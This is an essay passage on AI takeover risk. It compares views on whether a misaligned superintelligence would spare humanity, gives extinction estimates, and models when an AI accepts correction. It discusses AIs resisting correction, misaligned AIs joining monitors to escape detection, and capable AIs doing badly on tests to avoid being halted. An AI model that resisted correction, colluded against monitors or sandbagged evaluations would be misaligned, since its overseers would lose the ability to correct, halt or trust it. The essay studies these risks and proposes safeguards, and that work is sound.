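Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that unintended AI goals could well take few resources to satisfy. The main candidate is an AI that wants to score well in training. Developers could give such an AI what it wants for as long as it behaves safely, which would leave it less to gain from disempowering them. It is unknown whether the most capable AIs will have such goals, and one AI with open-ended goals could be enough to cause the trouble Mohseni describes.

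### Whether an AI that had won would spare people

An AI may fail to benefit people without harming them. The writer Matthew Barnett, who also questioned whether displacement is the usual outcome between unequal populations, argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people would be no worse off if an AI could get all it wants without touching what they have, and that an AI with limited goals would give up little to satisfy people who want only material comfort.

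But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and an AI with any goal has a reason to resist correction. In an extension of the model, people put a weight *c* on having control, and they would use full control to correct the AI with probability ρ. If the AI would otherwise achieve its goal completely, it accepts correction only if its alignment is at least ρ/(ρ + *c*). When *c* is 0.5, this threshold is 0.17 if correction is 10% likely and 0.64 if it is 90% likely. The more effective the oversight, the more aligned the AI must be to accept it. An AI could therefore let people live comfortably and still refuse them any say, as in subjugation.

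Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that an AI with no concern for people would kill them. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives two main reasons:

- Living things contain energy that the AI could use, and so does sunlight. If the AI surrounded the Sun to collect its energy, Earth would freeze whether or not the AI wanted anything on it. The existence of far larger resources elsewhere doesn't help, because the AI could take those and Earth's too.
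- People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival. Killing them may be easier than watching them for ever.

Soares says the horses left today survive mostly because some people like horses. An AI that liked having people around would likewise spare them, but he thinks getting an AI to care even a little is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

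Yudkowsky argues that Earth's small size wouldn't ensure that a superintelligence left it alone. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. For a superintelligence that used all the rest, leaving Earth that light would be like the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion, giving someone $77, which he doesn't do for everyone who asks.

Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, draws the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. He guesses that an AI would gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing people, mainly because keeping Earth habitable would slow its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people collectively spend far more than that on protecting nature, on strangers and on gods that others don't believe in. If sparing people takes so few resources, even an AI's very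 slight preference for them to live or die would decide whether it spared them. He doesn't think anyone can be confident that an AI would have no such preference about the civilisation that made it.

He gives equally little weight to the danger of a second superintelligence, because an advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to make it almost impossible for people to cause serious trouble. Another commenter suggests giving each person several superintelligent guards, which would take few resources to run compared with keeping the person alive.

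The comparison with Arnault's $77 doesn't settle the dispute, because it assumes that the AI doesn't care about humans even slightly. Arnault refuses most strangers, but he can easily pay $77 for something he cares about slightly.

Christiano's argument also has a gap, which Mohseni's formula helps to identify. Suppose people need a billionth of all resources. If *k* is 1, so that the most the AI could produce counts for about as much as the best outcome for people, an alignment of two billionths is enough. If *k* is a billion, the AI needs an alignment of at least 0.61 to give up the same billionth. A tiny amount of care is enough if the AI divides its resources among many aims, as people do, or has less and less use for each extra galaxy, but not if it puts everything into whatever yields most.

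Soares also doubts that slight care would take a form people would welcome. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but thinks it might then build an improved imitation of them, which he wouldn't count as sparing anyone. He accepts that his essay covers only a completely indifferent AI, so he and Christiano disagree more about how likely such an AI is than about what it would do.

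### Estimates of deaths after a takeover

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt added up three dangers for Redwood Research to estimate a 25% chance of extinction and deaths for half of humanity.

| Danger after a takeover by misaligned AIs | Chance that it causes extinction |
|---|---|
| Rapid industrial growth makes Earth uninhabitable | 15% |
| Killing people helps AIs to take or keep power | 5% |
| AIs positively want people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 4% |

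Greenblatt agrees with Soares that industrial growth by AIs with no reason to keep people alive would end up killing everyone. He estimates a chance of around 70% that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive and that it would be enough. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and mean giving up less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. They could give up even less by destroying people's bodies and storing copies of their minds, which he counts as death unless those people would have agreed to it.

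A small motive to save people might fail if the AIs were too impatient to wait a month, or if the motive was so minor that they never acted on it. It might also fail if several AIs were racing one another. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a few days' delay would make almost no difference to the AIs as a group but could make one of them lose the war.

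Rivalry among AIs may make conquest less likely but worse for people if it happens. People can hope to find allies among the competing AIs beforehand. If those allies lose or change sides, however, competition leaves the winners less able to be generous.

Levin, commenting on Greenblatt's notes, expects either few deaths or extinction. He thinks people would fight back, so building factories could kill them as a side effect only if AIs had first made everyone powerless almost at once. If he is right, outcomes between these extremes are less likely than Greenblatt supposes, and resistance could push AIs from ruling people towards removing them, as insurgencies have pushed some governments.

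All these numbers are guesses. Nobody has observed an AI with the power to decide whether humans survive, and the experts who have thought hardest about the question disagree about whether a slight preference for human survival would be common or extremely rare.

### How AI differs from earlier conquerors

At least to begin with, people decide what AIs want, when they are deployed and how many of them run. The Aztecs had no influence over what Cortés wanted, when he sailed or how many men he brought. People also start with the land, the factories and the armies. The Aztecs couldn't reach Spain, but people can enter the buildings where AIs run and switch them off.

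Developers influence what AIs want, and in this respect AI's history so far looks more like dog breeding than the arrival of a foreign army. An AI's goals come from its training, and developers can retrain or retire one that turns out badly. This influence has no parallel in the history of conquest. Las Casas, for example, spent years persuading a king to restrain colonists whose desires were already fixed.

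That influence is imperfect, because training rewards what developers can measure. Suppose an AI has an alignment of 0.94 but cares about a measure that reflects only a tenth of people's real welfare. By Mohseni's formula for this case, it behaves like an AI with an alignment of 0.61. He also cites studies in which AI systems have already acted as if they had goals their developers didn't intend.

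Aligned AIs also have to stay in the majority. If they leave 10% of resources to people and misaligned AIs keep everything, the misaligned ones grow faster unless they lose at least 10% to penalties on average. A 50% chance of detection and a fine of 20% of their resources would be just enough. If AIs do the monitoring, each misaligned AI that joins the monitors makes detection less likely, and past a certain point the misaligned AIs take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

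AIs could be worse than any human conqueror in one way. Settlers such as the colonists of Tasmania needed breathable air, crops, rain and clean water, just as the people they displaced did, so they had to leave the land fit for humans. An AI needs none of these for itself, and it could make Earth uninhabitable by building on it.

People's other great advantage is that they can choose when to deploy AI, or whether to stop. In Mohseni's model, they stop before AI becomes independent if they expect a worse bargain afterward than they have now. The AI could try to prevent this by promising them a good share, but, like a rising state, it might break its promise once it became much stronger.

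A moderately aligned AI may give people more reason to halt than an unaligned one would. In one of his examples, people halt even though both sides could have gained by continuing in 65% of the cases he tried if the AI has no alignment, in 86% if its alignment is 0.8, and in none if it is at least 0.998. At 0.8, people are already doing so well that they have more to lose from a worse bargain later.

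Stopping in time also requires knowing how capable the AI has become. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, every such AI that wants to keep running has a reason to do badly on tests, even if it means well. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone, and suggests tracking how much AI still depends on people for its labour, chips and power.

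The choice also rests more with a few companies and governments than with humanity as a whole. A developer that waits may only let another take the lead, and the people who control the chips could stay well off long after everyone else has lost their leverage. Mohseni advises everyone else to secure binding commitments early, while people can still refuse to continue.
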